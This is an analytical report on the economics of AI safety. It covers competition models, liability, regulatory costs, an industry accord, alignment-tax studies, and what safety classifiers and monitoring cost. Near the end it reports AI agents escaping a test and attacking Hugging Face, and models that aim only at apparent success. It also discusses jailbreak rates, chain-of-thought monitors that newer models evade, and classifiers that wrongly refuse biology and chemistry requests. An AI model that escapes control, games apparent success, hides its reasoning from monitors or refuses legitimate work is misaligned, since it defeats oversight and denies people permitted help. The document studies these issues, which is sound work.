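Rinehart's argument leaves open how competition would produce safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one way this could happen. In the model, a single provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes causes an accident. For example, it might give a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency would then be fined or its reputation would suffer. The provider bears none of these losses directly.

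Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training, which Tsoy measures by the number of training examples they collect. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, k is the number of examples the firm collects and n is the number the provider collects. The exponent β sets how fast accidents fall. If β is 1, doubling the effective number of examples halves the accident cost. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider help as much as 100 from the agency.

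The provider moves first and chooses n. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, decides how many examples to add and chooses how much to sell. In equilibrium, every firm has the same target for total safety training and adds enough to the provider's contribution to reach it.

Competition raises the target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and so sells more, partly at its rivals' expense. With two firms whose products are similar (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each extra dollar that one firm earns by cutting its accident costs takes 40 cents from the other's profit. With five firms, it takes a total of 73 cents from rivals. The firm counts the whole dollar when it decides what to spend, but the industry gains only 60 cents with two firms and 27 cents with five. If β is 1, the formulas imply that each firm's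 target is 29% above the industry's best level with two firms and 91% above it with five.

But adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 20%, because each sells less and so has less to gain from preventing accidents. The gap between the target and the industry's best level widens only because that level falls even faster. With many firms, the provider may take over all the safety training, since one set of examples serves every customer.

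The provider may still invest too little. Suppose extra training would cost it $1 million and save each of five firms $300,000 on its own training, for a total gain of $1.5 million. The provider has to spend the money before it negotiates fees with each firm separately. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription fee, it would recover half the gain, or $750,000, so it doesn't invest. The firms would be willing to cover the cost together, but separate negotiations don't require them to. When the provider does all the training, however, rivalry among the firms can raise what they will pay for safety enough to offset the shortfall.

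Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. The equations depend on this exclusion because they assume that accident costs rise in step with sales, fall on the firm and stay small relative to its earnings. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would meet none of these conditions. It might happen only once, and most of its victims would have no dealings with the firm.

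The model also has little bearing on rivalry between AI companies. When Tsoy sketched a version with several providers, competition lowered their fees and left safety investment unchanged. But in that version each firm is matched with a provider before the provider invests, which rules out the effect Daniela Amodei described, where a provider wins customers by being safer. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, which leaves out the loss of performance that worried Leike.

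### Marketing and fear

Critics say a company can profit from talking about safety without providing much of it. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a statement against the company's safety branding. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first".

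Dario Amodei had answered the charge of marketing at the Council on Foreign Relations the year before. He pointed to Anthropic's years of unprofitable interpretability research and to the first version of Claude, which the company held back for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. ChatGPT came out first, and Amodei thought the delay had real commercial consequences. These examples are decent evidence of sincerity, but only to the extent that Anthropic lost money by them, which makes them awkward for the claim that safety sells.

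Talking about safety may also frighten buyers. Gioino compares Anthropic with the airlines, which learned to keep the subject out of their advertising. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make readers think of a crash. But in the 1980s, during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights, Pan Am ran a campaign about its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

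Gioino sees the same danger in Amodei's warnings, which imply that the whole AI industry is unsafe, and notes that nearly half of American adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. Amodei replies that the public is sceptical because AI companies haven't yet delivered enough of the benefits they promised, such as cures for diseases.

The airline comparison is a better guide to advertising than to safety spending, since an airline can maintain its engines without advertising that it does. Anthropic's main customers also differ from nervous passengers. A company buying an AI system for thousands of employees has to ask what could go wrong, and may prefer a supplier that has an answer. Warnings can help the firm that gives them while hurting the industry, if they put some people off AI altogether but lead the rest to choose the supplier that seems most careful.

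### Safety that customers don't ask for

The reliability that customers pay for may not protect anyone else. Some of it does. A model that honestly reports what it has done, for example, is more useful to a programmer and easier for everyone to supervise. But customers can reward only what they notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes current models as pursuing something like apparent success at a task, which will satisfy a customer who can't check the work, at least for a while.

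Even when customers and outsiders have different interests, a safeguard could survive if it cost the firm very little. Amodei suggested in 2025 that Anthropic could block a "very narrow range of dangerous tasks" without making its models commercially unviable. He was thinking mainly of tasks involving biological, chemical and radiological weapons, which few paying customers need help with.

Harmful uses are harder to separate from legitimate ones in computer security, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but decided it was too dangerous for general release. Daniela Amodei acknowledged at Stanford that customers would all love to use it and that refusing them was uncomfortable. She said the tension between safety and revenue was now about time, because Anthropic wanted the flaws patched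 before it released the model, while customers wanted the model immediately.

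## The case that rules and liability decide, and what compliance has cost

American banks once suffered much less cash-machine fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. The security engineer Ross Anderson explained the difference in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In the other three countries the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to act. American banks spent less on security than the European ones, but they used the money more effectively.

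Banks had rivals in all four countries, but they were careful in one and careless in the other three, depending on who paid for a disputed withdrawal. The size of the security budget can't explain this difference, since the banks that spent more did worse. Still, four countries make a small sample, and their banks differed in other ways. People who hold the third view of AI competition expect the same pattern among AI firms.

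A fraudulent withdrawal takes a definite sum, and the victim knows which bank to blame. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that liability constrains AI companies less. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, spread across so many people that nobody can attribute them to one firm. Others could be too large for any firm or insurer to pay. For harms like these, the third view depends on rules that bind firms before anything goes wrong.

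### Why a firm might ask for a rule it wouldn't follow alone

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers had made safety failures expensive in older industries. They saw all three as weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge a complex model, regulators know less about it than its developer does, and a company that dislikes one country's law can move to another.

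They also give a condition for when a firm will keep its safety measures. Let p be the chance, in the firm's own estimate, that its rival will keep them too. The firm keeps its measures if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where a is its payoff if both firms keep them, b if it keeps them alone, c if it cuts alone and d if both cut. In the earlier example of two firms racing for a prize worth 100, these payoffs were 50, 35, 55 and 40. Cutting gained a firm 5 whatever its rival did, so even complete trust in the rival wouldn't have helped.

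Now suppose a law imposes an expected penalty of 6 on any firm that cuts its safety measures. The payoffs from cutting fall to 49 and 34, so each firm does better to keep its measures whatever the other does. If the regulator catches only one offence in ten, the fine must be 60 to keep the expected penalty at 6.

A weaker law can still help if firms trust each other. Courts judge carelessness partly by what is customary in a trade, so a firm that cuts safety measures alone may run a greater legal risk than two firms that both cut them. Suppose a firm that cuts alone expects to pay 9 in liability, while two firms that both cut pay nothing. Cutting alone is then worth 46, and a firm keeps its safety measures if it thinks its rival is at least 56% likely to do the same. If being the only careful firm were worth 38 instead of 35, the threshold would fall to 33%. Letting outsiders inspect a company's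 work can raise that perceived likelihood, because rivals then have some reason to believe the company's promises.

The original payoffs also explain why a firm might lobby for a rule that its own conduct would break. Both firms would gain if the rule were enforced, but either would lose by following it alone. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which in 2018 asked for a law on facial recognition that would require companies to invest in safeguards. Without liability or regulation, building safeguards against misuse might have cost any one company more than it gained from them.

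### The barrier-to-entry objection

Firms may make such requests out of self-interest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, partly because it keeps competitors out.

Suppose a rule costs every AI company $5 million a year in lawyers, audits and paperwork. A company with revenue of $5 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. If the rule stops the start-up from taking $20 million a year in profit from the large company, the large company gains a net $15 million a year, even if the rule doesn't improve safety.

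A firm might publicly ask for regulation either to get relief from a race or to create a barrier to competitors, so the details of the request are more informative. A firm that wants relief should accept an exemption for small companies that can't build a comparable model, while one that wants a barrier needs the rule to cover start-ups. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI models but leave less capable ones alone. That counts somewhat against the barrier explanation, although a licence for the most powerful models would still hinder a start-up that hoped to overtake OpenAI.

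A firm can also gain from a rule that requires only what it already does. Complying costs it almost nothing, while less careful rivals have to spend money to catch up. Even if the firm backs the rule for entirely selfish reasons, the rule makes its rivals' products safer.

### Whether rules make safety cheaper

The examples so far treat the cost of a safety measure as fixed. In 1991 the business economist Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules could push firms to find cleaner methods that might save enough to cover the cost of complying. A factory that has to stop dumping a solvent may learn to recycle it and then buy less. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The American banks loosely fit the hypothesis, since a stricter burden of proof went along with better security for less money.

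The usual objection is that a profit-seeking firm would have found such savings without a law. Porter answered that managers have limited attention and miss opportunities until something makes them look. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec et al., 2013), a review, found fairly good evidence that environmental rules prompt innovation, but mixed evidence that the innovation offsets the cost of complying.

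For AI, it may be enough that a rule leads firms to find cheaper ways to comply, even if compliance never becomes profitable. A filter that costs $10 million a year under a new rule might cost $4 million after two years of engineering, because every firm subject to the rule now wants a cheaper one. The filter still loses money, but a firm has less reason to evade the rule or lobby against it. This depends on how the rule is written, because nobody gains by inventing a better filter if the rule prescribes a particular one.

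### What the GDPR cost

The best evidence on what a common rule costs digital firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. It requires firms to secure personal data, keep records of how they use it and delete it on request. Firms that violate it face large fines. It applies to firms of every size that handle EU residents' data, including foreign ones.

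The most alarming figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them. In the quarters after it took effect, the number of new apps fell by half. Few people had used the apps that left, so most of the estimated harm comes from apps that developers never launched. Because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, half as many attempts means fewer hits. Using a model of users' choices and developers' decisions to enter the market, Janßen and colleagues calculated that in the long run the law reduces app use by about a third and consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by a similar proportion.

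Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group of comparable apps that the law didn't affect. Without one, it is hard to separate the GDPR's effect from everything else that changed in the store in 2018. They thought other factors might explain the changes better and that the paper probably overestimated the exits. This is a serious objection, and it makes the estimate of a third look more like an upper limit than a best guess.

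Websites depend on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many of these vendors collect personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. One week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share.

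Compliance costs may not have caused this, although it looks like the barrier that Stigler's followers would predict. A website that shares visitors' data with a careless vendor may be penalized itself, so it has reason to keep to well-known vendors. Most of the change had also disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Perhaps websites cut vendors out of fear and brought them back when no fines followed. If so, the brief drop is weak evidence of what lasting enforcement would do.

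The study with the strongest comparison group found the smallest cost. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) compared changes in EU firms' use of data and computing after the law with changes at comparable American firms over the same period. EU firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than they otherwise would have. They estimated that the law acted like a 22% rise in the price of data. But total production costs rose by only 0.1–0.6%, because data is a small part of what firms spend. If data made up 1% of a firm's costs, a 22% price rise would add 0.22% to the total.

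Demirer and colleagues also found that data and computing power are strong complements. A firm with less data can't easily make up for it with more computing, the obvious substitute, so it uses less of both. This weakens the case for the Porter hypothesis, at least in the short run. The same law would have cost more in an industry where data is a large part of the budget, as it is for some AI developers.

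Industry surveys quoted in Jiménez Hernández's slides about the study put compliance costs much higher, at about €1.7 million for a small or medium-sized firm and more than €70 million for a large organisation. According to the slides, the law affected over 20 million firms. If each had paid €1.7 million, the total would have been €34 trillion, roughly twice the EU's annual economic output. The surveys presumably reached firms that handle a lot of personal data and had taken privacy law seriously enough to buy advice about it. €1.7 million is nearly 6% of revenue for a firm that takes in €30 million, while €70 million is 0.35% for one that takes in €20 billion. Even if the amounts are far too high for a typical firm, smaller firms probably do spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance.

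Some compliance achieved very little. Under a separate EU law from the 2000s, websites need consent before they place most cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a visitor. In a 2025 analysis of its plan to simplify digital rules, the European Commission estimated that a consent banner costs the average website €400 a year, or €1.64 billion across the 4.1 million sites that have one. Visitors spend about 334 million hours a year on the banners, which the Commission valued at €3.4–5.6 billion if the time comes out of their leisure. Industry studies it quotes found that 54% of users accept all cookies and 26% reject all, often without making an informed decision. Only three of the 30 national authorities the Commission asked said the consent rule worked well.

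Here the law worked as the barrier and race models assume, since it applied to every competitor and most sites could comply. It still did little for privacy, because sites could comply by displaying a box and had an incentive to design it so that people would click "accept".

### The EU's product security law

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers nearly all products with digital elements, from smart doorbells to operating systems. Manufacturers must design them securely, handle newly discovered flaws, supply security updates and report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Under the act as adopted, most of these duties begin in December 2027.

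When the European Commission proposed the law in 2022, it estimated that complying would cost manufacturers up to €29 billion in total, about 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It expected the law to save companies €180–290 billion a year by reducing the damage from security incidents. If both estimates are right, the benefits are at least six times the costs. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, though, and nobody can observe how many attacks a law will prevent. Even if it overstated the benefits fivefold, they would still exceed the estimated costs.

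The manufacturers pay the 2%, while most of the savings go to the companies that use their products. A manufacturer that improved security on its own would struggle to recover the cost, but the act requires its rivals to make the same improvements. This is the kind of case that best supports the third view. The act also sets fines that a large firm would notice, up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

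### What AI laws cost, and how they shrank

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since 2024. Its most expensive duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. When the Commission proposed the act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system cost about €170,000. It expected compliance to add €6,000–7,000 and outside verification to add another €3,000–7,500, for a total of between 5% and 9% of that cost.

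Fixed costs could be much heavier for a small supplier. A study for the Commission estimated that a firm without a quality management system, the set of documented procedures that the act requires, would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up. That is 1–2% of revenue for a firm that sells a hundred systems at €170,000 each, but more than a start-up would earn from selling one.

Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement of June 2026 confirmed a delay to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin. The reasons for the delay were partly practical and partly political. *Digital Omnibus on AI*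 (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes delays in naming national authorities and in publishing the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", while several groups to their right wanted to simplify the act further.

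Delaying a common rule gives companies a reason not to prepare early for the next deadline. A company that spent money in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 was worse off than a rival that waited. Despite the delay, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, gained its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026 as planned, ComplexDiscovery notes.

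American states have chosen narrower laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed a version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws are much milder than the first proposals.

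| Law | Status | Highest penalties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | Every year |
| SB 53, California | In force | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| RAISE Act, earlier version | Replaced | $10 million, then $30 million | Dropped from the first draft |
| RAISE Act, final version | Begins January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Not required |

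The details of the Californian bills come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the New York penalties come from Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how the audit was dropped. It also reports a new cost, the fees that large developers will pay to fund the office that regulates them.

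Nobody has measured what these laws cost developers. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading AI models to read an early draft of the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The method is weak, as the spread of answers suggests, and the draft required audits that the final law does not. But even the highest estimate is small, coming to $562,000 at $200 an hour.

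The act's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For the smallest of these developers, $562,000 is 0.11% of revenue, and for one with revenue of $50 billion, it is about 0.001%. Rinehart presented the estimates as a warning about bureaucracy, but they are better evidence that a large AI company could easily afford to comply.

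Complying with these laws costs little because they mostly require documentation. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a particular filter or sets a maximum level of risk. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, which makes breaking a promise more expensive but also gives the company a reason to promise less. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, wanted to ensure that "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners", but the final penalties are too small for that. A $1 million fine won't deter a company that saves $10 million a year by dropping a misuse filter, even if it is certain to be caught, but bad publicity from a published violation might.

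New York also exempts companies that only use or build on other firms' models, and its definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26 computing operations in training. Training at that scale costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so almost no start-up will reach it. Small firms faced the same law as Google under the GDPR, but legislators have largely removed the barrier to entry in these laws by exempting the firms it could keep out. This leaves a gap in the common rule, because a developer with $400 million in revenue can train a model as dangerous as its larger rivals' and have fewer duties. Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, in which newcomers win customers because they face less scrutiny, applies to this kind of firm.

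### Leaving and lobbying

AI companies have threatened to leave markets more often than they have left. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data that spring, the company made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month, then restored it after adding privacy notices and an age check. Meta went further in 2024 and withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Abandoning a large market is expensive, so Askell and colleagues' worry that firms will relocate seems more serious for small countries than for the EU or California.

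Lobbying has been more common. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, with OpenAI arguing in a public letter that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53. That year the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws and has more than $100 million in commitments. The fund chose Bores as its first target.

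Most large AI companies fought SB 1047, even though its audits and penalties would have made it harder for start-ups to become serious competitors. This record fits badly with the idea that these companies want regulation mainly to shut out start-ups. It also counts against the more generous idea that they are all waiting for a rule that would let them stop racing. Firms may want a common rule in principle and still oppose every actual one, because each has a definite cost now and an uncertain effect on rivals, especially those in China.

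Anthropic is the company most likely to want a binding rule, but its own proposal was mild. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not have required the companies' outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

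A national law would apply more uniformly than a collection of state laws and would cost less to comply with. Its effect on safety would depend on how it compared with the laws it replaced. A draft this lenient wouldn't have kept out many competitors, so it gives little support to the barrier explanation. It looks more like a rule that stays close to Anthropic's existing practices.

### An accord without penalties

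The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is not legally binding. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and have a board committee review the results. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Meta's chief executive reportedly wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

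At first the commitments had no dates. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

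A company could meet every December deadline without making any model safer. Each company will also write its own minimum standards, so the six sets may differ. Self-regulation can work better than this. In a comparison of two American examples by Askell and colleagues, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry set up to inspect its own plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties, while the chemical programme has no such backing. The AI accord currently resembles the chemical programme, although the prospect of a later law gives the companies some reason to take it seriously.

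The companies being audited will choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Anderson pointed out the same problem in computer security. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the party that would rely on a product evaluated it, but under the later Common Criteria, the manufacturer paid a commercial laboratory to do so. A laboratory that fails too many products can expect to lose customers to one that fails fewer, so auditors also face competitive pressure to lower their standards.

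## How large the safety costs of AI systems are

A company has little reason to drop a safeguard to save 1% of its computing bill, but saving 25% would be a real temptation. Measured safety costs range from almost nothing to half of a model's score on a set of reasoning tests, and much of the difference comes from how carefully developers do the safety work.

### Lost performance

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the first study of the alignment tax, found that the tax was smaller for large models. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models of different sizes a long prompt containing example conversations that showed good behavior. The prompt lowered small models' scores on tasks such as coding, but large models' scores fell little or not at all.

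OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) found losses in question answering and translation, but it also found gains. On a test built around common misconceptions, the trained model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a later and broader study of RLHF also found losses, including in reading comprehension. The best remedy was to blend the model's parameters from before and after training, though a slight loss remained.

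In a large commercial model, the loss in performance can be too small to detect. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave the model's average score on multiple-choice exams as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

Losses were much larger in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of training data, one with a long chain of reasoning before each response and the other with the same short thought every time, followed by a flat refusal. They then tested the model on two sets of mathematics problems, one set of PhD-level science questions, and 1,000 new harmful questions.

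| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With safety training, long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With safety training, short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe, but worse at these problems than it was before being trained to reason. The long reasoning lowered its score by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

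Results also varied between models. A 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost 1 point on the science questions after the long-reasoning training, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points and became no safer.

The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. A company releasing a flagship model would train for far longer and mix in other material, so these figures are better evidence about hasty safety training than about how much performance a careful developer has to give up. They also show that a firm can save on development but end up with a model that performs worse.

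Two recent methods try to prevent the loss. Training changes a model in many small steps, and each step can be pictured as an arrow. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a few hundred ordinary examples to estimate which directions matter for the model's general abilities. They then remove the part of each safety step that points in those directions:

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

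Here, g is the original safety step, the columns of U are the directions to protect, and g′ is the step actually taken. If g is (3, 4) and the first direction matters for general ability, g′ is (0, 4). This step still moves the model towards safety, and should do so without affecting its other skills.

Ordinary safety training cut the score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 64.3% to 51.9% on a test of following precise instructions. With the correction, the model scored 64.0% and resisted harmful requests about as well as it did without the correction. The correction worked less well on Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, whose score fell from 67.3% to 57.7% with it and to 43.3% without it. In one comparison, the correction raised training time by about 60%, while the older remedy of mixing in general training data more than doubled it.

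*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that keeps each layer's output on 1,000 ordinary examples the same, or nearly so. If W is a layer's weights and K its inputs on those examples, the method allows only weight changes Δ for which ΔK is zero or close to it, so the layer's output, (W + Δ)K, stays at or near WK.

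Niu and colleagues tested two models on seven general benchmarks each, and 12 of the 14 scores moved by less than a point. The largest loss was about 3 points, on a test of following instructions. On one safety test, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 42% to 20%, while its score on a mathematics test stayed at about 75%. An older method, SafeRLHF, cut that mathematics score to 45%. A trade-off remained, however, because when the researchers protected more ordinary examples, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe, as fewer directions were left for the safety training to use.

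Tsoy cites both methods to support the assumption that more safety training needn't make a model less useful. The assumption seems roughly right for Qwen but not for Llama 3.1, which still lost almost 10 points. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The GPT-4 figures suggest that large developers can do better, but those figures are for RLHF as a whole, including the part that makes answers more helpful.

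### The cost of running safeguards

Some safety costs recur every time a customer uses the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI systems that read conversations and block help with dangerous topics such as chemical and biological weapons. In tests of the first version, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that running them took 23.7% more computing. The share of conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant.

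*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this overhead "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The researchers first built a classifier that read each question together with its answer. It caught more attacks but used about 50% more compute than the old system. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. Together with newer models and other engineering, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4.

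The last step was to add probes, simple formulas that detect signs of harmful content in the numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. They require almost no extra computation and reduced the overhead by another factor of eight. Applied to the original 23.7%, these changes first raise the overhead to roughly 36%, then cut it to 7% and finally to just under 1%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of about 1% and a refusal rate of one harmless request in 2,000. The probes came from interpretability research, which Dario Amodei said in 2024 still had no commercial use.

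A company that spends $10 billion a year on inference, the computing that answers users' requests, would pay an extra $2.37 billion for the 2025 classifiers or about $100 million for the 2026 version. If its revenue were $47 billion, the annual rate that Anthropic had passed by May 2026 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, the classifiers' cost would fall from 5% of revenue to 0.2%. A rival could have offered noticeably lower prices by going without the 2025 classifiers. The saving from going without the 2026 version would hardly matter in a market where Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8.

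OpenAI pays much more to monitor its AI agents. It expanded this monitoring after some of them broke out of a test in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring takes "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". If OpenAI spent $2 billion a year on the computing it monitors, the monitoring would cost about another $400 million.

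An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of this monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Customers don't see the monitoring either, so a company that quietly cut it would save significant money and lose no sales unless something went wrong. Competition is therefore most likely to push firms to cut costs of this kind.

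One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that a small model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly. The small model is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its reasoning, but it needs more computing in total. A firm that used that extra computing on the larger model instead would get slightly better answers. OpenAI calls what the firm gives up by choosing the small model a monitorability tax. Its size depends on the models and how long each one thinks, so OpenAI gave no single percentage.

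In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.86, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. They found that asking the model follow-up questions about what it had done raised the score. A firm can limit the extra computing by asking these questions only in suspicious cases.

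Some of this readability may arise without deliberate effort. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training models on problems with checkable answers can make their reasoning easier to monitor. But allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes weakened this benefit while improving performance. Researchers can also train for readability directly, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports improvements even in models whose reasoning nobody had damaged first. Commercial models have meanwhile become harder to monitor. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, can do more without writing out its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol could, and reading its chain of thought catches less.

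### Refused work

A safeguard that costs little to run can still lose a firm revenue by turning away paying customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to another model, Opus 4.8, along with apparent attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It acknowledged that the safeguards were too broad and caught most requests related to biology and chemistry, explaining that it had wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could.

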